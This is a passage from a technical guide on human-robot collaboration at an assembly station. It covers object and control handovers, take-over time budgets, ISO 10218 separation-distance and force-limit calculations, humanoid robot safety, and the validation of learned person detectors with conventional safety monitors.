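The version without touch sensing did hardly better than a robot that opened its hands every time, which would have scored 50%. The touch history covers about the last 0.9 seconds. In one trial, two tugs of 3.8 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds left the hands closed, but the same force sustained for about 1.5 seconds opened them. Marra and colleagues also ran recorded disturbances through two policies. The policy that used only the current force crossed the opening threshold 51 times, while the one that used the history crossed it 3 times. Short tugs remained the weak point, and the best version was right in only 60% of those trials.

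The robot takes several times longer than a person to release an object after the receiver pulls, partly because of its training. In the demonstrations, the operator released the box about a second after the participant announced the pull, and the policy learned from that timing. An assembler used to taking things from colleagues may think the gripper has jammed. A signal that release is coming would help. The robot in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) gave no such signal, and 76% of participants reported being unsure when it would let go.

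Scheidemann and colleagues developed a system that chooses how to present an object to the person receiving it. It generates pictures of hands using a tool, compares them with the hand in front of the camera, and turns the tool to suit the closest match. Twelve participants took five objects from a legged robot under this method and an older one. With the new method, they could use the object without any adjustment in 16 of 60 handovers, compared with 6 under the older method, and the exchange failed in 3, compared with 5. However, the hand was visible to the robot at the start in only 37 of 85 recorded handovers. Integrators who want an arm to adapt to an assembler's hands therefore need to place a camera where the hands are visible.

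When an assembler hands a cracked housing back to a robot, she needs to know when the robot is holding it. The gripper in *Handover Control for Human-Robot and Robot-Robot Collaboration* adjusted its force to the load and to any slipping. Adjusting the force was ineffective on its own, so the robot also gave the person cues through touch.

### What handover benchmarks measure

Ortenzi and colleagues found that most experiments used a single type of object and that researchers had studied the physical exchange less than the approach. The most common measure was the success rate, which doesn't show why a handover failed. In *R2HandoverSim*, Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026) offer a shared simulated test for robots that hand objects to people. It uses 16 objects and checks whether the arm can find a path, bring the object near the hand, fit the gripper around it, leave the person's grasping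 area free and avoid touching the hand. They ran four published methods through the simulation and then tried them on a real arm in 600 handovers with 30 participants.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people | Perceived safety (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% | 3.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% | 2.8 |

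The method that did best in simulation also did best with people, but the runner-up in simulation, Contact-Handover, came last with them. It had touched the simulated hand least often, in 3.6% of trials, yet participants felt least safe with it because the gripper's fingers sometimes covered the place where they wanted to hold the object. The other three methods did better with people than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to participants turning their wrists to make up for awkward angles; the simulated hand never moves. The simulation also fixes the object to the gripper and never tests the release, so an integrator could use such a benchmark to choose how the arm should present a housing, but not when the gripper should open.

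### Handing over control

Nobody can see control change hands, so its rules have to be more explicit. Suppose the camera system cannot match the housing in the gripper to the work order, and the arm will reach the edge of the shared space in ten seconds. The station asks the assembler to guide the arm by hand. A specification for this handover has to settle six things:

- **Trigger:** the failed match. She may also take control unprompted, as drivers often do according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026).
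- **Warning:** a tone and a short message that names the problem and the action, such as "Unknown part: guide the arm".
- **Time budget:** ten seconds, from the warning until the arm reaches the shared space.
- **State before and after:** the gripper stays closed throughout, and the arm stands still when she takes over, so that she doesn't inherit a movement.
- **Confirmation:** she squeezes the enabling switch, which permits motion only while she holds it, and the display changes to show that she has control. Until then, control stays where it was.
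- **Fallback:** if she does nothing, the arm stops at the edge.

The budget has to cover the time she needs to notice the warning, understand it and act. Most measurements of take-over times come from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies in which drivers took over from an automated car. The mean time per study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The totals in the table below are rounded from these measurements, but the split into three stages is only an illustration.

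| | Average across studies | Slowest study |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 0.7 s | 3.0 s |
| Understand it | 1.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Act | 1.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Total take-over time | 2.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Left over from a 10 s warning | 7.3 s | 9.8 s too few |

At the reduced speed of 250 mm per second, an arm covers about 0.7 metres in the average take-over time and almost 5 metres in the slowest. It therefore has to stay out of the shared space until the person taking over confirms. A longer warning helps only partly, because people use some of the extra time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites analyses in which each additional second of warning lengthened the take-over by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If that held for longer warnings, doubling the warning to 20 seconds would add 2 to 3 seconds to the take-over, and the slowest take-over would still finish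 after the deadline.

Some of the driving results should carry over to robots. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that people react later to a visual warning than to sound or vibration, and later when another task occupies their eyes. Seating a bearing occupies an assembler's eyes, so a lamp alone is a bad warning. People can also take over quickly but badly, which is why driving researchers measure the steering and braking that follow. An equivalent measure at the assembly station is whether the assembler's first push moves the housing in the right direction.

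Drivers' takeover times are a poor guide to how long an assembler will need. A driver faces the road with practised controls within reach, whereas the assembler may have her back to the arm, a bearing in each hand and little experience of guiding the robot, so she could well take longer. However, a robot arm can usually stop and wait, which a car in fast traffic can't do safely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* found that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators, and a workbench differs from a car more than a simulator does. The 2.7-second average is useful for rejecting a time budget that is obviously too short. To set the actual value, the integrator has to time the station's own operators during real work and plan for the slowest of them.

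### When a transfer fails

If nobody takes control, the robot must enter a safe state without help. For this arm, that means staying still outside the shared space with the gripper closed. A humanoid that is balancing a load may need to put it down first. The station should then call someone else, because repeating the same tone to an assembler who is busy or unwell achieves little.

How the arm should respond to a failed handover depends on who is touching the housing. If the assembler never reaches for it, the arm can put it on a side tray. Ortenzi and colleagues call this an indirect handover and note that it gives the receiver more freedom over when and how to grasp the object. If she is touching the housing but doesn't have a firm hold, the arm should keep its grip and stay still, since pulling back could catch her fingers. If the housing falls, the arm should stop rather than try to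 catch it. The gripper must also stay closed in a power cut, and she must be able to push the unpowered arm aside if it has trapped her hand.

### Why restarting takes a deliberate act

If the arm pauses because the assembler's hand is close, it can continue without a restart procedure once the sensors show that she has moved away. Such pauses are ordinary turn-taking, and the bench would be unworkable if she had to walk to a button after each one. A restart procedure is needed after a fault, a failed transfer or a press of the emergency button, because the normal cycle doesn't cover these events.

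After a scanner detects someone and stops a robot arm, a clear scanner field does not mean that the person has left the shared space. Suppose an assembler trips the scanner, the arm stops, and she steps past the scanner's field to pick up a fallen bearing. An automatic restart would move the arm while she is bent down beside it. A restart button inside the shared space has a similar flaw, because she could press it with one hand while the other is under the housing. Placing the button outside, where the whole space is in view, keeps the person restarting the arm out of its reach and lets them check for anyone else.

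Restarting the arm should take two actions. The first, a reset, confirms that the space is clear without moving anything, and the second starts the arm. Between the two, the planner has to reread the state of the station, because the assembler may have removed or put down a housing while the arm was stopped, which would make the old list of steps wrong. Few of the published requirements in the teamwork taxonomy cover restarting, so a team that copies them will probably have to add these rules itself.

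### Showing who is in command

A supervisor, a maintenance technician and a trainee may all stand at the same station. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, argue that the robot's interface should show who may currently command it, for which task and for how long, which approvals are pending and who can override. They would overlay this information on the workspace through a headset, but accept that ordinary displays can also show it. They report no experiments in this position paper, but propose testing such displays by changing the operator partway through a task and measuring whether the robot attributes commands to the right person.

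Two of their points apply even with a plain screen above the bench. First, the robot shouldn't treat everything it hears as an order. A technician who tells a trainee "then it picks up the cover" isn't asking for a cover. Second, an approval needs a stated scope, because "OK" could mean this one movement, the whole list of steps or everything until the end of the shift. An experienced worker might give a trainee control of one step and keep the right to interrupt it.

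The station should save the same information that it displays. A useful record of a control handover looks like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time of request and of confirmation | 10:42:07 and 10:42:13 |
| From and to | Planner to assembler |
| Scope | Guide the arm to the side tray, this housing only |
| Reason | Part doesn't match the work order |
| State at transfer | Arm still, gripper closed |
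| End | Assembler returned control at 10:42:40 |

The employer can use the actual take-over times in the record, six seconds in this case, to correct the time budget. The record can also show that the assembler didn't answer a request because her hands were full, so that no one blames her for ignoring it.

### A sample rule set

The rules below are for the gear-housing station. The times are starting values that the integrator has to check with the people who will work there. The permitted speeds, distances and contact forces come from the safety standards.

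**Object handover**

1. The arm offers a housing only when the camera system sees both of the assembler's hands, empty. A steady light marks the offer.
2. The arm stands still before she touches the housing.
3. A touch, a tap or a short tug never opens the gripper.
4. The gripper opens only after she has carried nearly all the weight and resisted a small movement up and down for one second. A click announces the release.
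5. After release, the arm stays still until her hands and the housing are clear.
6. If she hasn't touched the housing after ten seconds, the arm puts it on the side tray, provided her hands are out of the way. No timer ever opens the gripper in mid-air.
7. If she is touching the housing without a firm hold, the arm keeps its grip, stays still and signals that it is waiting.
8. When she hands something to the robot, the gripper closes, tests its hold and signals before she lets go.

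**Control handover**

1. One party at a time directs the arm's motion, and the screen names that party and the task.
2. A request for take-over uses sound and text, and states the reason and the action needed.
3. The arm stays outside the shared space until the assembler confirms. Without confirmation, control doesn't change.
4. At the moment of transfer, the arm stands still with the gripper closed.
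5. If nobody confirms within ten seconds, the arm remains stopped and the station calls the supervisor.
6. She returns control by a deliberate action. Letting go of the enabling switch stops the arm but does not hand it back to the planner.
7. Anyone may stop the arm at any time, whoever has control, and nobody can cancel another person's stop from inside the shared space.
8. After a fault, a failed transfer or an emergency stop, a person outside the shared space checks that it is empty, resets the system and then starts the arm separately.
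9. The station records every request, confirmation, refusal and timeout.

Rule 4 for objects will sometimes make the robot release a housing late, which will annoy an assembler who already has a firm grip on it. With a heavy casting, an occasional late release is better than an early one. But if she has to tug at every tenth housing, the integrator should change the rule before she starts working around it.

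## Separation distances and contact limits in the safety standards

The sample rules for the gear-housing station did not set how fast the arm may move near the assembler, how close it may come or how hard it may touch her. The integrator calculates these limits from ISO 10218, mostly by one of two methods. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm so that it is at rest before she can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps its force and pressure. Each method uses a short formula that needs only school physics, and deriving it shows which parts of a station are worth spending money on.

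### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

Van der Hoeven (2025), in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, reports that the revision lengthened Part 1, for robot manufacturers, from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2, for integrators, from 72 to 223. Much of the new text spells out what the 2011 edition only implied. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the old Part 1 required a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. She leads the ISO working group behind the revision and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. She says every manufacturer has gaps to close before the old edition lapses, probably in spring 2027.

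Until this revision, the detailed rules for people and robots working together were in a separate technical specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066. It described four methods: a monitored stop, hand guiding (in which a person leads the arm), speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Part 2 has absorbed its content. The last three methods remain ways of collaborating, and the final two have formulas. The new edition also defines a safety function called monitored standstill, which checks that a powered arm isn't moving.

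The change from "collaborative robot" to "collaborative application" also affects who does the calculations. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the earlier one still defined collaborative operation in terms of robots designed for it. Under the later edition, the manufacturer supplies capabilities, such as monitoring the arm's speed, and the integrator has to work out the distances and speeds at which those capabilities should take effect.

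Several of the new functions in Part 1 affect those calculations. One limits the arm's stopping time and another its stopping distance, so a heavier housing can't lengthen the stop beyond what the integrator assumed. The manual must give the response times of the safety functions. Checksums let a technician see whether someone has changed the safety settings. Manufacturers must also assess cyber threats, because anyone who raised the speed limit over the network would make the calculated distance too short.

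Part 1 sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 mm per second. Every other robot is Class II. Hartmann and colleagues report that Class I requires PL b and Class II requires PL d, so the limits on dangerous failures are ten to thirty times looser for Class I. This makes light robots cheaper to build, but the classification is based on the robot alone, without anything it will hold. The arm at the gear-housing station moves at 1 metre per second, which puts it in Class II.

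The default levels in Part 2 largely replace an older blanket requirement for PL d. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that designers may depart from a default if they do and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. That option suits unusual machines, but for an ordinary station the extra paperwork will probably cost more than a controller that meets the default.

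The standard covers only industrial workplaces and excludes medical and military uses, household products and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). It also excludes the hazards of travel when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, which matters for humanoids. The Official Journal of the European Union listed both parts of the standard on 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions, a company that follows them can now presume that it meets the Machinery Directive requirements they cover. Integrators should check the listing again when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive in January 2027.

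### Speed and separation monitoring

Suppose the assembler walks towards the moving arm. The sensor needs a moment to register her, and the controller needs another to order a stop. Together these make up the reaction time Tᵣ, during which the arm keeps its full speed vᵣ. It then brakes for a stopping time Tₛ and covers a stopping distance Sₛ. She keeps walking at speed vₕ the whole time. The arm comes to rest before they meet if the distance between them at the start was at least

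S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₚ + Zᵣ

The first term is the distance she moves, the second is the distance the arm moves during the reaction time, and the third is the distance it moves while braking. C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Zₚ and Zᵣ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes a definition that measures the distance from any moving hazardous part of the robot system. At the station, that means measuring from the corner of the housing rather than the gripper.

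If nothing measures the person's speed, the integrator assumes 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The other values here are assumptions for the station: a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, constant braking at 5 m/s², an intrusion allowance of 20 cm, and position errors of 5 cm for the person and 1 cm for the robot. A robot moving at speed vᵣ and braking at a constant rate a stops in vᵣ/a seconds, over a distance of vᵣ²/2a metres.

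| Term | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler's travel | 0.48 m | 0.24 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Arm's travel while braking | 0.10 m | 0.01 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position error, person | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Position error, robot | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Required distance (from unrounded terms) | 0.94 m | 0.53 m |

When the arm moves at full speed, about half the separation distance comes from the assembler's walking, so cutting the arm's speed to a quarter reduces the total by less than half. At full speed, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm, because the assembler and the arm both keep moving. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe monitoring by external observer systems built into the cell. The sensor and the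 arm may then come from different suppliers, and the integrator has to add up the delays across the whole system.

An arm that knows how far away she is can use the formula in reverse. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves it for the highest permitted speed at a given distance S:

v = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² + 2a(S − C)) − aTᵣ − vₕ

Here C stands for all the allowances together, which come to 26 cm at the station.

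| Distance to the assembler | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 1.10 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.39 m/s |
| 0.42 m | 0 |

Under separation monitoring, the arm can therefore never put a housing into the assembler's hands. With these values, it has to stop when she is 42 cm away, and she has to come to it. She can safely take the housing from an arm at monitored standstill. But under the sample rules, the gripper also makes a small test movement while she holds the housing, and the integrator needs the contact limits for that movement.

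Published examples give similar distances, although they need checking. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 80 cm for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, whereas the station's values would give 66 cm. A camera system that reacted 0.07 seconds more slowly would explain the difference.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation distance of only 23.6 cm for an arm moving at 5 metres per second, before allowances for intrusion or for errors in the person's position. The addition is correct, but the example's stopping time of 100 milliseconds is inconsistent with its stopping distance of 5 cm. Braking at a constant rate from 5 metres per second in that time would take 25 cm, which raises the result to 43.6 cm. The two stopping figures may come from different tests, and an integrator who copied them would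 place the arm 20 cm too close.

*Safe physical HRI* used half the arm's top speed in its calculations to account for the arm slowing during a stop. Half is the correct average if the arm brakes at a constant rate, but it is too low for the reaction time, before the arm begins to slow.

The assumed walking speed may also be too low. A reaching hand can briefly move faster than a walking person, and the formula should cover cases such as an assembler lunging for a rolling bearing. At 2 metres per second, the required distance at the station grows from 0.94 to 1.06 metres.

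### Power and force limiting

IBF Solutions distinguishes between contact in which the robot pushes a hand aside and contact in which it clamps the hand against something. Part 2 of the standard sets limits on force, which matter most for broad surfaces such as a padded arm, and limits on pressure, which matter most for sharp edges. Engineers use a model with two masses and a spring to convert a force limit into a speed limit.

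Treat the hand as a mass mₕ, the arm and housing together as a mass mᵣ, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. If they meet at a relative speed v, the energy available to squeeze the spring is ½μv². The quantity μ = mₕmᵣ/(mₕ + mᵣ) is called the reduced mass. The remaining energy only carries the hand and the arm along together. A spring squeezed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = kx and stores ½kx², which equals F²/2k. At the moment of greatest force, all the available energy is in the spring:

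F²/2k = ½μv², and therefore v = F/√(kμ)

This example uses round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, and an integrator must replace them with the standard's own figures for the hand. It assumes a force limit of 200 newtons, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, a hand mass of 0.5 kg, and a mass of 15 kg for the arm with its housing. The reduced mass is 0.48 kg, and the highest relative speed is 200/√(50,000 × 0.48), or about 1.29 metres per second.

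A hand lying on the bench can't move away, so it acts as if it were immensely heavy. The reduced mass therefore rises to the full 15 kg, and the permitted speed drops to 0.23 metres per second. An edge lowers the permitted force because it concentrates the contact on a small area. If the housing touches the hand along a strip of 0.2 cm² and the pressure limit is 200 newtons per cm², the force may not exceed 40 newtons.

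| | Flat face, 200 N | Sharp edge, 40 N |
|---|---|---|
| Hand free to move | 1.29 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand against the bench | 0.23 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

The permitted speed for the same arm is more than twenty times higher in the best case than in the worst. If the hand is free to move, a lighter robot would hardly raise the permitted speed, because the reduced mass can't exceed the hand's own 0.5 kg. Even an infinitely heavy arm could move at 1.26 metres per second. If the hand is pinned against the bench, halving the moving mass raises the permitted speed by about 40%, while covering the sharp edge raises it fivefold. The integrator should therefore look at the housing and the bench before choosing a smaller arm. A Class I robot would not solve the problem either, since its 50 newtons on that edge would produce 250 newtons per cm².

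The permitted speed is the speed at which the arm and the assembler's hand approach each other. If her free hand moves towards the flat face at 0.5 metres per second, the arm may move towards her hand at no more than 0.79 metres per second. The formula covers only the first impact. An arm that has trapped a hand can keep pushing with its motors, so the controller has to limit that force separately and let her get free.

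Human tissue doesn't behave like an ideal spring, and a robot arm's effective mass depends on its posture and joints, so a calculated speed is a starting value for a test in which the real arm strikes a measuring instrument.

### The cost in productivity

According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the integrator usually sets one constant speed low enough for the worst possible collision at the workplace, and the robot keeps to it even when nobody is near. This reduces the robot's output. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reports that most improvements in operator safety have reduced efficiency, and that less efficient systems are less accepted. Low acceptance can become a safety problem if frustrated workers start to bypass the protective devices.

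A slow arm reduces output only when the next step has to wait for it. If the rack is 1.5 metres from the bench, the round trip takes 3 seconds at 1 metre per second and 12 seconds at 0.25, ignoring acceleration. Over 240 housings, the difference adds up to 36 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The assembler loses none of that time, because she spends most of each two-minute cycle fitting bearings, and the arm can fetch the next housing while she works. On a line that needs a part every fifteen seconds, the extra nine seconds would cut output by more than a third. Companies with slow manual work therefore have little reason to resist the speed limits, but those with fast cycles may be better off with a fence.

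Much of the research tries to reduce the time lost to unnecessary stops by measuring the person's position continuously. A light curtain stops the arm however far the person is from the gripper. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* instead describes a separation distance that the system updates after every movement, and argues for keeping it as short as possible to avoid needless braking. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites methods that calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach in the next few moments. With continuous measurements of the person's pose, the robot can keep working when someone is only about 20 cm away.

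A distance of 20 cm is less than half the 42 cm at which the station's arm has to stop. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 20 cm in an eighth of a second. The system would have to sense the person, react and brake within that time, with no margin for measurement errors, unless it can show that this person can't reach the arm so quickly. The method is promising for a slow arm with fast sensors, but it requires proof that the measurements are reliable. The arm speeds up when the system detects nobody nearby, so if learned software makes that judgement and misses a person, that person is exposed to a faster arm.

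A cheaper remedy is for the integrator to place the rack so that most of the arm's path lies more than 0.94 metres from where the assembler can stand. The arm can run at full speed on that part of the path without new software. It can then slow down under separation monitoring as it nears the bench and rely on contact limits for the last few centimetres. *Safe physical HRI* also works towards treating the two methods together.

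### The balancing robot

Both formulas are based on the assumption that a stopped robot is harmless. This is nearly true of an arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes hold it when the power goes off. But a two-legged robot needs power to stand, so if a protective stop cuts the power, the robot falls and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect.

Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics presented on 15 September 2026, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Treated as a uniform rod toppling from its feet, it would release about 1,100 joules, and its head would hit the floor at roughly 7 metres per second. The contact with a flat housing face in the earlier example involved 0.4 joules. Only part of the fall's energy would go into a person underneath, but any plausible share would far exceed the contact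 limits.

The separation formula also causes problems. A robot that could fall in any direction needs a clearance of at least its own height, plus whatever it carries. A controlled stop avoids the fall but takes longer. If sitting down took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.4 metres while the robot reacted and stopped, compared with 0.48 metres at the gear-housing station. Few warehouse aisles have that much room. The robot would have to react while people are still far away, or slow down early enough to be able to stop quickly.

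Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third-generation Digit's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. A later version had a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered after the button is pressed until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that this version had a safety controller for functions at PL d.

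A category 1 stop is the right choice for a machine that has to balance, but it requires the motors, battery and balancing software to keep working until the robot is down. If the controller fails, a walking robot has no safe state until it is on the floor, whereas a fixed arm stands still. Designers can add backup power or use a posture that shortens the fall, but they also have to keep people out of reach in case of faults these measures don't cover.

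No finished ISO standard covers these hazards. In the proposal for a new one, BSI explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes industrial robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industry. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that standards were lagging behind the technology.

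The new project, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whatever their number of legs or wheels. The group drafting it has avoided defining "humanoid" because its members could not easily agree on how many arms or legs one has. The standard covers only the robot, and a second part will cover integrating such robots into workplaces. ISO lists the project as a committee draft under consultation. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference that the group was aiming for publication around May 2028.

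Digit 5 will probably reach customers first. Agility plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. Earlier models had to work behind barriers, but the company says the new one can work near people without barriers. It uses cameras, other sensors and AI software to detect people, and it can go around them, stop or sit down. It signals its movements with lights and sounds. TechAU also reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close.

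So far, these are the manufacturer's claims. The robot is expected to carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, but does not have one yet. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the robot's main computer is part of the safety file that the company is still building. Agility has a commercial interest in removing the barriers. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports. The company also proposed the new ISO standard and contributes to it, so the committee gains practical knowledge from a company with a stake in the result.

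According to the same article, Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Those hours are some evidence of how reliably the machines walk and lift, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform beside people, because the earlier models worked behind barriers. A buyer who wants Digit 5 before the standard exists should ask for its stopping time and distance under full load, the faults that can still make it fall, and an assessment by someone other than Agility.

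## AI components that carry out safety functions

A separation distance of 0.94 metres protects the assembler only if a sensor detects her at that distance. If the integrator uses the station's learned camera software for this instead of a laser scanner, someone has to show that the software rarely misses a person. Engineers developed the usual methods of demonstrating reliability for relays and processors, and these methods are poorly suited to neural networks.

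### Why a learned detector has no simple failure rate

Relays fail more or less independently of one another and of what is on the workbench, so engineers can test a few hundred and predict how the next batch will behave. But a trained network doesn't wear out, and it normally gives the same answer to the same image, so its mistakes depend on what the camera sees. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that such systems seem to behave randomly even though the algorithm is deterministic, because their surroundings vary so much.

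The errors therefore come in clusters. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera during 1% of working hours, and the detector misses one entry in 100 during those hours and none at other times. On average, it misses one entry in 10,000. But with 20 entries an hour, it misses the assembler about once in every five hours of low sun.

When a network is retrained, data added to reduce one risk can weaken the protection against another, according to TR 5469. The training images take the place of a written specification, so an engineer can't isolate the part of the network that handles crouching workers and test it alone.

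Performance can also drift while the network stays the same, for instance when the seasons change the light or a technician fits a slightly different sensor. The drafters give an example similar to the gear-housing station, in which a model estimates the minimum safe distance to an operator from distance measurements. If someone speeds up the machine, the measurements look the same, but the model's estimates are wrong.

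### How much testing a low failure rate requires

If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ has to run the test until that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, and therefore T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The most lenient rate in PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours, which makes the required test time T about three million hours. One station running continuously would need 342 years to reach that total. A thousand stations each running 4,000 hours a year would need nine months if no dangerous failures occurred. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

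The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours of use, that nobody changes the network, and that someone notices every failure. Clustered errors and retraining break these assumptions. Failures can also go unnoticed, because a missed entry usually hurts nobody and leaves no trace, so the tester needs a second sensor to count the entries that the camera missed.

Counting misses per entry is often easier. A detector that misses one entry in 10,000, at a station with 20 entries an hour, produces 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 misses an hour, or one every 500 hours. That is 2,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is only a rough guide, since performance levels describe random faults in control systems. It assumes that every entry has the same chance of a miss and that a miss lasts the whole entry. It also ignores all other protection. When the detector misses the assembler,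 the arm may be at the rack, or a separate scanner may stop the arm.

The table shows what a test without a single miss would establish with 95% confidence.

| Independent entries, none missed | Miss rate not yet ruled out | Misses per hour at 20 entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.006 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 60 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.000001 |

A supplier can't reach 60 million by counting video frames, because thirty frames of one entry all show the same apron in the same light and amount to little more than one test. TR 5469 acknowledges that testers cannot find a hard upper limit for a network's error rate. They can calculate a confidence interval, but it holds only if the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system meets in use. TR 5469 also suggests including more of the rare events that would do serious harm. This is sensible, but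 testers must then weight the results by how often those events happen in use before quoting a rate.

### Letting a conventional monitor overrule the learned part

Since so few projects can test for three million hours, the main design answer is to deny the learned component the last word. A conventional monitor, with no learned parts, checks each command before it reaches the motors. At the gear-housing station it could work like this:

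1. The planner chooses the next step, and the software proposes a movement towards the bench at 1 metre per second.
2. The monitor reads the arm's position and speed from its joints and the distance to the assembler from a laser scanner.
3. It calculates the highest speed from which the arm could still stop in time. With the assembler 0.80 metres away, the separation formula allows 0.77 metres per second.
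4. It passes on a slower command unchanged and cuts a faster one to the limit. At 0.42 metres it stops the arm.
5. It measures whether the arm has obeyed, and cuts the power if it hasn't.

TR 5469 describes two kinds of monitor. One switches to a backup action, such as a stop, when it detects danger. The other, often called a safety filter or safety cage, alters commands so that they stay within limits. Both have to predict the arm's motion, because the arm has momentum and a monitor that waited until the distance was unsafe would brake too late. Engineers can define the set of positions and speeds from which a conventional controller can still keep the system safe, and prove that a model of the arm never leaves that set.

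A monitor greatly reduces the evidence needed, because the integrator has to show only that the scanner, the stopping data and a short program are correct, whatever the planner outputs. But it also reduces performance. The drafters warn that if the limits are too simple, the whole system behaves like the limiter and the learned component adds nothing. At the station, an accurate prediction of where the assembler's hand will be is of little use if the monitor always stops the arm 42 cm away.

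### When the monitor needs to recognize people

A typical laser scanner measures distances in one flat plane. It can't distinguish a hand from a tray, and it misses an arm reaching over the plane. Enforcing a rule such as "never close the gripper while a finger is between its jaws" therefore requires a camera and software that recognizes fingers. A monitor that enforces this rule has its own learned detector, which may fail in the same situations as the component the monitor is supposed to check.

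Adding a second detector helps less if both tend to miss the same entries. If each misses one entry in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same entry once in 100 million. At 20 entries an hour, that is 0.0000002 misses an hour, within the range of PL d. But if the second detector misses just 1% of the entries the first one misses, the rate is a hundred times higher, in the range of PL a. To make shared errors less likely, TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and types of sensor. A different type of sensor is probably the most valuable for the station, since radar doesn't depend on light, whereas two networks trained on the same pictures will share many gaps.

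The network's confidence is a poor indicator of error because, according to the drafters, classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Software can also check for images unlike the training data, but simple limits on brightness or contrast are unlikely to catch all of them, and a more elaborate check may itself need machine learning.

Handing the monitoring to a person doesn't solve the problem either. In Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024), doctoral researcher Marea de Koning warns that people get worse at stepping in when a machine works by itself. TR 5469's drafters also describe a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car because he hasn't noticed the black ice.

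A better compromise is to give the learned component a narrower task. TR 5469 includes the example of a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse, using a neural network to estimate from camera images how far away everything is. Conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and orders a protective stop. Developers don't have to define what a person looks like, and testers can check the estimated distances with a tape measure. The network could still overestimate the distance to a person, and TR 5469 leaves open how many images would be enough to train or test it.

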